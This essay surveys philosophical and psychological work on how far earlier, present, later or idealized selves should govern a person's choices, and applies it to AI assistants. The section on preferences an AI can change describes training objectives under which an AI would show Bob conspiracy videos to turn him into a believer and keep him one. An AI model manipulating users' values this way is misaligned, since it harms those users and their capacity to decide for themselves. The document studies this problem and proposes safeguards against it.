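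Bratman also applied the condition to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. He pays for the intention alone, so by the afternoon you have either won the money or lost it, and drinking gains you nothing. Nobody who drank the toxin merely to honour the plan would be glad of it at the end, so the condition supports the pianist's resolve but not this kind of stubbornness.

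The pianist at the table still makes the choice. Bratman thinks the pianist is a planner even while he is tempted, and cares how he will see the evening once it is over. Alice could reason like this on Friday if she expected that on Saturday she would be glad if she had eaten the lentils and sorry if she had eaten a burger. But the pianist's plan ends with the show, and a plan to eat healthily has no set end, so Alice might look back on her choice one way on Saturday and another at seventy.

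### Binding a self who will disagree

The pianist has the same values after the show as he had that morning, but in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who expects his values to change. As Pettigrew retells it, Pyotr is a young Russian count and a socialist who will one day inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel the document. Years later his father dies, and Pyotr, by then thoroughly bourgeois, asks her to cancel it.

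The no-regret condition doesn't help Anna, because the self who looks back will be the older Pyotr, and he would regret the gift. Parfit thought she should refuse him anyway. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Pyotr can't, according to Parfit, because in a morally important sense he is no longer the man Anna made her promise to.

This verdict may be unreliable, because most readers probably prefer the young man's politics. Suppose young Pyotr had instead been a hard-hearted landlord who made Anna promise never to let him give land away, and he grew generous at fifty. Few people would want her to keep that promise. In both versions Anna makes a promise and Pyotr later changes his mind, so readers may be siding with the better ideals rather than with the earlier self.

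Morton (2013), in *Deliberating for Our Far Future Selves*, gives another reason to doubt the young man's authority. She argues that a person deciding for a distant later self must be confident that this self will see the force of her reasons as she sees it now. Being the same person and knowing what the later self's reasons will be are not enough. Someone setting out to write a book over several years may well have that confidence, but Pyotr wants the document because he lacks it.

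### Values that a person has given up

The main reply to Pyotr is that people no longer have to honor values they have abandoned. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, recalls two old examples. A boy of six decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and nobody thinks the man of fifty owes him the ride. Parfit badly wanted to be a poet when he was young, but couldn't see why this gave him any reason to write poems once he no longer wanted to.

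Later values aren't always better informed, so Franklin-Hall explains this differently. To value something is partly to judge it worthwhile, and people can revise their judgments. Weighing a man's discarded values against his current ones ignores the fact that he has made up his mind. He needn't have thought hard about it. His ideals may have faded, so long as he can still understand them and explain why he no longer shares them, as the older Pyotr presumably can.

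This supports the self who is choosing now, but when Pyotr is fifty, that self is the landowner. If young Pyotr may refuse his older self's advice, his older self may refuse to obey him for the same reason. Yet when the young man signs the document, he is also making a present choice about something he cares about now. The view that the choosing self should decide doesn't settle whether he is entitled to take a choice away from somebody who will be choosing later.

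Dementia makes the reply harder to apply, because it can destroy a person's ability to revise her values. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. Dworkin argued that both her autonomy and her interests were reasons for doctors to follow it. He distinguished people's *experiential interests* in pleasure and comfort from their *critical interests* in living what they judge to be a good life. He thought that once someone can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, others should go by the view she used to hold.

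Rebecca Dresser, who writes on law and medical ethics, thought doctors should consider patients' present interests, which depend on what they can still experience and care about. She called it "nonsense" to claim that privacy or dignity affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. She also pointed out that people who sign advance directives may be wrong about what life with dementia will be like.

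Others have looked for a position between these two. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska would let a patient's present outlook decide for as long as she can still care about things. Franklin-Hall objects with the case of Ms Bell, who once badly wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family and now happily gives them away to neighbours. Suppose she still cares about some things at eighty-five but about nothing at eighty-eight. On Jaworska's account, her old wish would not count at eighty-five but would matter again three years later.

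Franklin-Hall would consider each of Ms Bell's values separately. If she can still grasp why the heirlooms mattered, she has changed her mind and her children should accept it. If she can't, then in Dennis McKerlie's phrase, which Franklin-Hall borrows, "the disease changed her mind", and her old wish still counts for something, alongside the pleasure she now gets from giving. To weigh the two, her children should picture their mother as she was just before the illness, looking at her present life with sympathy and knowing that she will soon be living it.

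He sets life-and-death cases aside, so this doesn't settle what to do about Margo, but it suggests that both her directive and her evident enjoyment of life should count for something. Bratman's condition gives no way to choose between them, because Margo will never recover and look back, whereas psychiatric patients who sign instructions for their next episode of illness usually expect to do so.

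### Ideal selves as advisors

The healthy Ms Bell who watches her own dementia is an idealized self. Consulting her seems harmless, but Carlsmith, who co-wrote Claude's constitution, objects to giving such selves the final say. For some time his best guess was that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, but he came to think this view can't provide the authoritative standard many people want from it.

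He asks which idealized version of a person is supposed to decide. A novel could contain no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turn its readers into egoists, including an altruist who knows it would convert her. If her idealized self has read everything, that self is an egoist, and the altruist has to decide whether the book would enlighten or brainwash her. The order in which she read things might also matter. Full information doesn't obviously help, because she could know every fact and still be torn between two things she wants for their own sake.

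Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery for a purpose he can only compare to happiness or abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The larger one tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and the ordinary Carlsmith cannot tell whether he is hearing from a wiser self or from something that is now basically an alien.

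This is the problem of *indeterminacy*, and the obvious solutions lead to *circularity*. The altruist could choose the idealization she favours today, but she may be torn about that too, and if she isn't, she leaves no way to correct today's opinion about procedures. Or she could choose the one her idealized self would favour, but then she must already have picked an idealized self. A person's approval of the process that changed her isn't enough to justify it, because effective brainwashing produces that approval too. So would the assistant that soothed away Alice's worries about her health in the second version of her story.

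Carlsmith's third objection is to *passivity*. A person might believe that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then become fully informed. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her situation. She can't look that up, so she has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, and not only once all the facts are in. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out to be a Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. Ideal selves can still be excellent advisors, but each person has to decide which of them to listen to.

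Defenders of idealization can reasonably reply that most sensible procedures may lead to much the same place, and that even if they don't, their results may overlap enough to rule out some choices. Carlsmith grants much of this. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagreed about jazz.

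Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, suggests that the actual person should choose which of her ideal selves to trust, much as people appoint a trustee. The example is an environmentalist called Greenie, whose values could develop coherently into those of a marine biologist, a green investment banker or a violent eco-terrorist. Horne considers letting all these ideal selves vote, but doubts that Greenie could work out the result or feel much moved by it. Letting Greenie choose respects her freedom, but it offers little protection if she finds the eco-terrorist thrilling, as Horne admits she might.

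Carlsmith's objections apply most strongly to proposals that idealize heavily, such as coherent extrapolated volition. They barely apply to an assistant that asks whether Alice would still want the burger if she knew her test results, since nearly every version of her would give the same answer. The change in her values over a year of dinners with her friends is a harder case. If people partly create their values by choosing, the question of whether Alice ultimately cares more about those dinners or about living to ninety may have no answer for an AI to find until she decides.

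## The case for giving no single moment the last word

If the later self always decides, a choice can be justified by the love it creates, but giving the present self the final say lets a woman decide at thirty how she will have to live at sixty. The obvious compromise is to give both selves a say. One way is to treat them as parties with competing claims and weigh those claims. Another is to examine how the earlier self became the later one, rather than ask which is right.

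### A committee of selves

Pettigrew spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that parents have less time for their friends, which he would mind, but he had watched colleagues stop minding once they had children. He came to think that someone in this position should see herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions for now, and Pettigrew explained in 2021 that it will eventually hand over to the next.

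She uses her own beliefs about what is likely to happen. Every self wants those beliefs to be accurate, so none can complain if she relies on the best evidence she has. But the others could complain if she consulted only her own wants. So for each outcome she takes the score, or *utility*, that each self living in that outcome would give it, and averages the scores:

value of an outcome = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

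Each u is one self's utility, each w is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If she isn't sure what a choice will lead to, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman rates having a child at 4 and not having one at 10. If she has a child, her later self will rate parenthood at 9. If she doesn't, her later self will rate childlessness at 8. Her past selves get no weight for the moment, and w is the weight of her present self:

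having a child: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

not having one: 10w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + 2w

Having a child scores higher only if w is below 1/7, which means counting her later self more than six times as heavily as her present one. With equal weights, childlessness scores 9 and having a child scores 6.5. This seems about right, since a child would lower her present self's score by six points and raise her later self's by only one. How badly she would rate childlessness if she were a mother doesn't matter, because she never becomes one in that outcome.

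The threshold can be far less demanding. In an example of Pettigrew's, Aneri rates a career in the police at 3 and one in conservation at 5. If she trained for the police, she would rate that career at 10. If she chose conservation, she would still rate it at 5. She should join the police as long as her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight.

Counting past selves can change the result. Suppose that at twenty the woman in the parenthood example rated having a child at 10 and not having one at 2, and that she turned down several jobs abroad to save for a family. If she now gives her twenty-year-old self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.3 and her later self 0.5, having a child scores 7.7 and not having one scores 7.4.

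Franklin-Hall would presumably object that she has changed her mind about children and has no obligation to honour her old wish. Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to give such a wish some weight, at least if the earlier self made sacrifices. His Blandine spent years practising and studying to become a musician, suddenly lost interest in music, and then won a place to study physics thanks to that work. He compares her to Roshni, whose grandmother put her own interests aside to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He thinks Roshni may reasonably let that hope tip the balance after her grandmother's death, and that Blandine may do the same with her earlier wish to be a musician.

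The two cases seem to differ, because the grandmother died still wanting Roshni to go, while Blandine gave up her ambition. Pettigrew replies that the young musician, considered as a self in her own right, never gave it up, but ceased to exist with her values intact. This reply works only if selves are more basic than the person they belong to, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that averaging across moments ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. Roshni can't admit a mistake on her grandmother's behalf the way Blandine can when she says "I was wrong about music".

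### Who sets the weights, and on what scale

The present self sets the weights, including her own. Pettigrew finds very few rules of rationality that limit her. He suggests she might give more weight to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values, but he doesn't require it. He doesn't require equal weights either, because they might alienate her from her own decisions. The limits he accepts are closer to moral ones. She must give some weight to the future selves her decision will affect, and perhaps some to past selves whose sacrifices she has benefited from. He admits that this leaves her a lot of freedom. The woman in the example could reasonably give her present self a weight of 0.1 and have the child, or 0.2 and not have it.

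So the present self regains much of the authority that averaging was supposed to take from her. Letting the later self set the weights wouldn't help, because as a mother she would presumably prefer 0.1.

Carroll and colleagues admire this framework but see two further problems with it. If a person resets the weights at every decision, her plans may be inconsistent. The woman might start adoption proceedings with a weight of 0.1 on her present self, then reset it to 0.3 a year later and withdraw. She would have followed the rule both times and wasted a year on the proceedings. The weights are also hard to separate from the scores. When she rates parenthood at 4 today, her rating may already reflect how much she cares about the contented mother she could become, and the average would then count that future self twice.

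Averaging also requires a 9 from one self to mean as much as a 9 from another. The standard way to measure utility is with gambles, on a scale where a person's worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1. If she is indifferent between a week in Wales for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the week in Wales scores 0.7. But the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and averaging two selves who use different scales would be like averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit. Doubling both later scores in the parenthood example, to 18 and 16, would describe the same later preferences but move the threshold for having a child from 1/7 to 1/4.

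Putting every self's preferences on the same scale from 0 to 1 would treat a man who has grown placid as caring just as intensely as he did at twenty. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining what it would be like to be each of them. To compare her selves this way, a would-be parent would have to judge whether it is worse to be herself now and lose her job, or to be her later self and see her child lose a job, and people may lack that kind of foresight. Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods for comparing different people works for different selves, though he thinks a closely related method does.

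### Preferences that an AI can change

When an AI acts for someone, it may also change the person whose scores it is trying to raise. Carroll and colleagues study this by extending the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time. In the usual model, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a reward. The agent looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward in total. The extended model, which they call a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, has five parts:

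- the states s that the world can be in
- the cognitive states θ that the person can be in
- the actions a that the AI can take
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores actions from that state's point of view, including actions taken while the person is in a different state

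A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step (say, an evening), an AI can show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a believer, and an evening without them turns him back. In his natural state, Bob scores an evening without videos at 10 and an evening with them at −100. As a believer, he scores an evening without videos at −100 and an evening with them at 100. The table gives the totals over three evenings if Bob starts in his natural state. Its first three rows use the same three scoring methods as Alice's evenings of fast food.

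| Objective | Whose scoring counts | Videos every evening | Nothing every evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is when each evening begins | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 300 | 30 |
| Privileged reward | Natural Bob, if the designers choose him | −300 | 30 |
| Privileged reward | Believing Bob, if the designers choose him | 300 | −300 |

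Under the real-time objective, the AI should turn Bob into a believer only if it plans at least three evenings ahead. Over two evenings, the videos would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so it would leave him alone. Over three or more, his enthusiasm as a believer would outweigh the initial loss. Under the final-reward objective, the AI should show him the videos even if there is only one evening, because he will be a believer by the end of it and will score it at 100.

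The initial-reward objective protects Bob as long as he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a believer, the AI will try to keep him one, and will convert him again if he lapses. The objective can also lead the AI to change people. Carroll and colleagues borrow Parfit's case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI following his initial scores should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

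The privileged-reward objective uses one set of scores that the designers think is correct. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this group because an idealized self would supply the scores. The objective works well if the designers choose good scores, but it includes no method for choosing them.

Bob is fictional, and whether real systems change people this way is an empirical question, but the objectives roughly resemble how some real systems are trained. Carroll and colleagues think that training recommender systems on long-term engagement comes closest to real-time reward, and that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers can resemble final reward.

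The same paper describes Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and has some energy, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. These scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to go by natural Bob's scores, not the believer's, and leave him alone. They would also want it to get Diana off the sofa, but no formula that uses only the scores can produce both results.

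### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that avoids having to choose between the selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach would score it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total score under state θ's reward function. Among the policies that pass, the AI should pick one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

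The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each self Taylor might become would prefer her own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. Each self only compares the policy with inaction on her own scale, so nobody has to compare one self's rating of 9 with another's.

Most of the paper's examples aren't like Taylor's. Natural Bob loses 110 points for every evening of videos, so he vetoes them all, and tired Diana also vetoes every nudge. The woman who rates parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 10 would veto any encouragement to have a child, however happy it would make her later. Doing nothing always passes because it is never worse than itself, and in cases like these it is the only option that passes.

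Selves who would exist only if the AI created them also have a veto. Suppose the AI could filter out conspiracy videos before Bob came across them. Natural Bob would be pleased, but a Bob who believed the conspiracies would be furious. That Bob counts as reachable because the AI could create him by showing Bob the videos. The rule therefore forbids the filter, even if the AI would never show Bob the videos.

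Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very conservative. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and they don't think an AI that people use every day can avoid influencing them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve. A friend who knew Bob and Diana would probably treat the two differently without consulting any scores, because she would know what the videos and the exercise were doing to them.

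### Learning to value something

The philosopher Agnes Callard examines one kind of value change in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so her present values can't fully explain why she makes the effort. She has only a dim idea of what she will later hear in the music, so she can't appeal to that either. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*. They are provisional, and the student knows they are inadequate and hopes to replace them with better ones. For instance, she might promise herself a treat for sitting through a symphony while hoping that one day she won't need the treat.

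The student measures her progress against the listener she hopes to become, so that future listener has some authority over her. If the slow movement bores her, she takes this as a sign that she has more to learn. But her present self has to do the learning, and she may well discover after a year that she still prefers country music. On this account, it is misleading to ask which of the two should decide, because the student is partway between them throughout.

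Callard sees the decision to become a parent as one moment in a longer process of learning to value parenthood. A woman who wants to want a child, and has spent two years minding her sister's baby to find out whether she could, might score parenthood at 4. A woman who has never thought about having a child might give it the same score, though the two seem quite different.

One of Pettigrew's own examples shows what the scores can miss. Giang values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about fun. He expects this to happen if he sees more of his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires. An AI that knew only how he scored evenings of joking would keep him away from Gail. Still, Pettigrew doesn't think a wish to have different values should override everything else a person wants. He is surely right, since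 people sometimes wish they cared more about things that would make them miserable.

Callard's account is most useful for changes that people work toward. Pyotr, the young socialist, didn't aspire to become a landowner with a landowner's opinions, and Alice didn't go to dinner with her friends to stop caring about living to ninety. Effort isn't always a good sign, either, since a cult recruit may try just as hard as the music student to appreciate something she only dimly grasps.

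### Setting limits on the change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that developers build assistants to meet an agreed ideal of what a good assistant does, rather than to satisfy a user's preferences, which may conflict or change. Such an assistant would understand the values behind a request. If a user faced options that seemed impossible to compare, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which was best. It would let her values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, as long as the change was normatively acceptable. It would not manipulate or restrict those values. The paper leaves society to decide what counts as acceptable.

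In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI try to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints. The AI must not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as her momentary wants and her deeper values. It must not leave her too dissatisfied with what happened, shift her preferences too far, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

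Here, later judgment serves as a limit. The AI must keep D, a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events as judged by her preferences at a chosen final time T, below some tolerance ε. Under the final-reward objective, the AI gains more the more delighted she becomes, whereas this constraint only requires that she not be too unhappy. The designers still have to choose T.

Once Bob believed the conspiracy theories, he would be content with his videos, so this constraint alone wouldn't protect him, but the limit on influence might. It caps how far the AI's policy can move a person's preferences from what they would have been under some *baseline* policy, such as minimal intervention. Suppose we measure Bob's preferences by how often he would choose conspiracy videos for himself. Left alone, he would choose them 5% of the time. With the AI's encouragement, this rises to 15%, 30%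 and 50% over three evenings, so he is 10, 25 and then 45 percentage points from the baseline, for a total of 80. Either a limit of 60 on the total or a limit of 30 on any one evening would rule this out. Kanwal and Tran describe the per-evening limit as a way to control the speed of change, but as written, it caps the distance from the baseline, so the AI could still move Bob by 30 points on the first evening.

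Their model also tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, so it can distinguish Bob from Diana. The videos give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to go for a run needn't give Diana any. This is an advantage over working from the scores alone, but it doesn't help with changes that involve no factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran say that the constraint on beliefs doesn't apply to moral disagreements.

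### Legitimate change without a favoured self

The case of Pyotr suggests a test for whether a change of values is legitimate that doesn't require deciding in advance which values are better. People who condemn the methods that turned a socialist into a landowner should also condemn the same methods when they are used to turn a landowner into a socialist. Bans on lying and on drugging someone without his knowledge easily pass this test, and the two Pyotrs could agree on both, although they agree on little else. Selves who disagree about which values a person should end up with may still agree that some ways of changing them are unacceptable.

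Even these bans can be hard to apply neutrally. Believing Bob doesn't think the videos are lies. Showing that they made his beliefs less accurate requires choosing a standard of evidence, which he will probably reject. The loss of accuracy seems a good reason to overrule him, but doing so means siding with natural Bob about what counts as evidence.

Limits on how far a person may change usually favour the earlier self, because they penalise any movement away from the baseline. A heavy drinker's baseline may be another ten years of heavy drinking. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, and that comparing with no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. But anyone who picks a different baseline for the drinker has already decided that sobriety would be an improvement.

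Asking people's permission seems more promising. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can score changes from one cognitive state to another, not just the AI's actions. Giang would approve of being changed by Gail, and natural Bob would presumably refuse to become a believer. On a day when she had plenty of energy, Diana might sign up for nudges, but she might withdraw her permission once she was on the sofa. The AI would then have to choose between an earlier instruction and a later one, as Alice's assistant did.

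People can disagree about whether a change in someone's values was good even when the way it came about passes every reasonable test. Pettigrew mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the country they move to. Suppose a man emigrates by choice, nobody deceives him, and over fifteen years he comes to care less about his family's traditions and more about his independence. He may say he has grown up while his brother at home says he has lost himself, even if they agree on every fact about how he changed. Kanwal and Tran concede that, once a model allows preferences to change, somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

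A definition of legitimate change can rule out some ways of changing a person's values without ranking her earlier and later selves, but it gives no basis for choosing between two honest methods that lead to different values. An assistant that never lied to Alice, never rushed her and kept her options open could acceptably leave her caring most about living to ninety, or about long dinners with her friends.

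## Do people see their future selves as themselves?

Suppose an assistant offers to run Alice's affairs at forty by the judgment she will have at seventy. If she sees the woman of seventy as herself, accepting means governing her own life with the benefit of hindsight, but if that woman feels like a stranger, it is closer to taking a stranger's orders. People do defer to strangers on some matters. Alice would let a surveyor she had never met overrule her about damp in her house, but she wouldn't let him decide whether she should have children, which is the kind of question a later self would claim authority over.

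The dispute about whose judgment should count depends partly on how far people see their future selves as themselves. Psychologists have mostly studied this by offering people money.

### Psychological connectedness

People value $100 tomorrow more than $100 in ten years. Bartels and Rips argue in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* that this is partly because people feel more closely linked to the person who will get the money tomorrow. The idea comes from Parfit, who thought a person's concern for a later self could reasonably depend on their *psychological connectedness*, meaning how much the two share in personality, tastes, beliefs, values, ambitions and ideals. He wrote that "it cannot be irrational to care less" when little of what matters will survive. Connectedness usually decreases with time.

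In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) propose that people value later rewards in proportion to their connectedness to their future selves, which is the share of their defining features they expect to persist. As an invented example, suppose a woman who expected to stay exactly the same would value $100 in a year as much as $90 today. If she expects only 80% of her defining features to last the year, she would value the $100 at 0.8 × $90 = $72. She would then choose $80 today over $100 in a year, which she wouldn't have done if she expected to stay the same.

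### Two circles

The best-known version of the overlapping circles comes from Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*. They adapted a scale that other psychologists had devised to measure how close people feel to someone else. Participants pick one of seven pairs of circles to show how similar they feel to themselves in ten years, then pick again to show how connected they feel. They also rate how much they care about and like that future self.

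Sixty-five Stanford students did this and, at least a week later, made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one in 10 to 75 days. Students who had felt more similar to their future selves chose to wait more often, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for feeling connected was 0.30. Caring about the future self did not reliably predict patience, which is odd because caring is supposed to be why connected people wait. These figures aren't very stable. Among 93 students who answered the questions in the same session as they made their choices, caring had a weak relation to patience (0.21) and feeling connected had almost none (0.07). Similarity held up best, so the researchers relied on it from then on.

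They also surveyed 155 adults around San Francisco, aged 20 to 86. People who felt more similar to their future selves tended to have more assets, but similarity had no significant relation to debts. The correlation with assets was 0.34, or 0.23 after allowing for age, which means similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation that age left unexplained. The survey couldn't show whether the feeling of similarity came before the assets. Someone with a paid-off house may find it pleasant to identify with the person who will be living in it. An earlier study by Shane Frederick, which asked people to rate their similarity to future selves from 1 to 100, found no significant link with patience.

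UCLA Anderson Review's *Wealth Building Behavioral Trait Holds Up in Large-Scale Study* describes a much larger test, in which Hal Hershfield (Ersner-Hershfield in the 2009 paper) and two co-authors analysed a nationally representative 2016 survey of nearly 6,400 Americans. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how connected they were to the person they expected to be in five years. The average was 68 and the most common answer was 100, so most Americans don't seem to regard themselves five years from now as strangers. But the answers varied a good deal by age and race. People aged 25 to 34 averaged 56.5, and those aged 55 to 61 averaged 75. White respondents averaged 73 and Black respondents 52.

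People with higher scores had more savings and felt more secure financially. Both links remained after adjustment for age, income, education, ethnicity, gender, and factors such as numeracy, financial knowledge and money habits. But the link with savings shrank by about three-quarters, and the link with financial security by about two-thirds. After the adjustments, people who scored about 33 points higher were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have over $1,000 saved. The adjusted figures may understate the effect. If feeling connected to their future selves leads people to form a habit of saving, adjusting for that habit removes part of the effect.

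The score was not significantly related to people's propensity to plan, measured by whether they set financial goals and worked out steps to reach them. The Review suggests that people who feel connected may save by habit and need plans less. Someone can also be sure they'll be much the same in five years without having thought about what they'll need then.

### Changing how connected people feel

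Bartels and Urminsky tested whether connectedness causes patience by trying to change how connected students felt to their future selves. A week or two before graduation, some of the 141 students read that their core identity was likely to change radically around that time, and others read that it had been fixed since the end of adolescence. They then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one student would actually receive their choice. Students who had read about change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait the year, compared with $51 for the others.

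In another of their experiments, 97 undergraduates judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. Ten sounds harder, and the students asked about ten felt slightly less connected to their future selves afterward. They were also willing to wait 1.8 months less, on average, for the price of a laptop to fall. In an online version with 71 adults, the task affected choices over a year but had no significant effect on choices over a month, so the effect seems to be separate from present bias, the extra pull of an immediate reward.

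Small prompts produced these effects. If the thought of finding ten reasons instead of two can make someone feel less connected to her future self, her answer probably isn't a settled conviction about who she is, so it would be an unreliable basis for deciding how much authority that self should have.

Connectedness doesn't always make people hold on to their money, either. Urminsky and Frederick (2012), in *To Know and To Care*, found that concern for the future affected financial decisions only when people considered what they would be giving up later. *A joint account with my future self* (2023) found that people who expect their income to rise often fail to spend more now, partly because they see their richer future self as a different person with separate money. When the researchers strengthened people's sense of continuity, they more readily raised their current spending in anticipation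 of the higher income.

### Meeting oneself at seventy

Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, tried to make the future self easier to imagine. In the first of four experiments, published in 2011, fifty students wore virtual-reality headsets and looked into a virtual mirror. Some saw their present face, and others saw themselves at about seventy. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into a retirement fund, compared with $80 for the rest. A second experiment, with 21 people, compared seeing one's own aged face with seeing somebody else's, to test whether simply thinking about old age could explain the difference.

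The other two experiments took place online with about forty people each. Participants used a slider to choose how much of their pay to save while looking at a photograph of themselves, either as they were or aged. In one experiment, the face smiled or frowned as the slider moved, and people who saw their aged face chose to save 6.76% of their pay, compared with 5.20% for those who saw their current face. In the other, the face stayed neutral, and the figures were 6.17% and 4.41%.

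All four results were in the same direction, but the samples were very small and nobody put real money into a pension. The first two results are also not statistically significant at the usual threshold on a standard two-sided test.

Hershfield later helped test the idea on 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023, *Saving for retirement*). Over a month, half of them received eight messages inviting them to take a selfie and see themselves about twenty years older, while the other half received messages that simply urged them to save. The invitation made no significant difference to either of the main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance, which were whether people signed up for regular deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution at all. It did increase one-off contributions, which the researchers decided to analyse separately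 only later. Of those invited, 1.7% made one, against 1.5% of the others.

That is a difference of 57 people. If all the extra contributors were among the 6,843 customers who took a selfie, the aged photo led about one in 120 of them to contribute. Robalino and colleagues still consider the method good value because messages are so cheap, and they may well be right. But the effect is very small compared with the doubling in the virtual mirror.

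Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either current or aged photographs of themselves. Those who saw aged photographs felt more negative about their future selves. These negative feelings were associated with feeling less close to their future selves over the next five days and with slightly fewer retirement activities six months later.

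### Similar or connected?

Feeling similar to a future self and feeling connected to it correlated at only 0.47 among the Stanford students, and a later experiment found that the two had opposite effects. Many researchers still treat them as the same thing, and some average the two answers.

Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues (2024), in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, had 90 male students act out a conversation with a self ten years older who had achieved some ambition. Each man then chose a new habit to start. A week later, 73% said they had started it and meant to continue. Each extra point of connection on the seven-point scale of circles roughly doubled the odds of starting and meaning to continue, while each extra point of similarity roughly halved them. Giving some of the men an aged body in virtual reality made no detectable difference.

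This result is fragile because only 24 men failed to follow through, and the analysis had to separate the effects of two related answers while controlling for nine other variables. But it makes sense. A student who intends to become a surgeon should expect to change a lot in ten years, but he can still think of the surgeon as himself. The student in Callard's music class would presumably say that she is unlike the listener she hopes to become but closely connected to her.

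If so, a low similarity score is a poor reason to deny authority to a person's later self, because the person may have given that score only because they expect to learn a lot.

### Getting better and getting worse

People see some changes as a greater threat to who they are than others. In five studies reported in *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017), people considered ways they might change. They saw improvement as less of a break with their present selves than decline, or than change in no stated direction. Changes they expected and wanted also disrupted their sense of continuity less than other changes did. In Molouki and Bartels's earlier paper, *Personal Change and the Continuity of Identity*, the gap between improvement and decline was widest when people expected to improve.

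Molouki, Chen and colleagues suggest in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity* that people have theories about how they will develop, and that a change feels disruptive when it conflicts with those theories. For example, a boy who always assumed he would outgrow his shyness would still feel like the same person when he did.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found something similar when people judged others. Observers were more likely to think a behaviour reflected a person's "true self" if they considered it morally good, and their own values influenced what they considered good.

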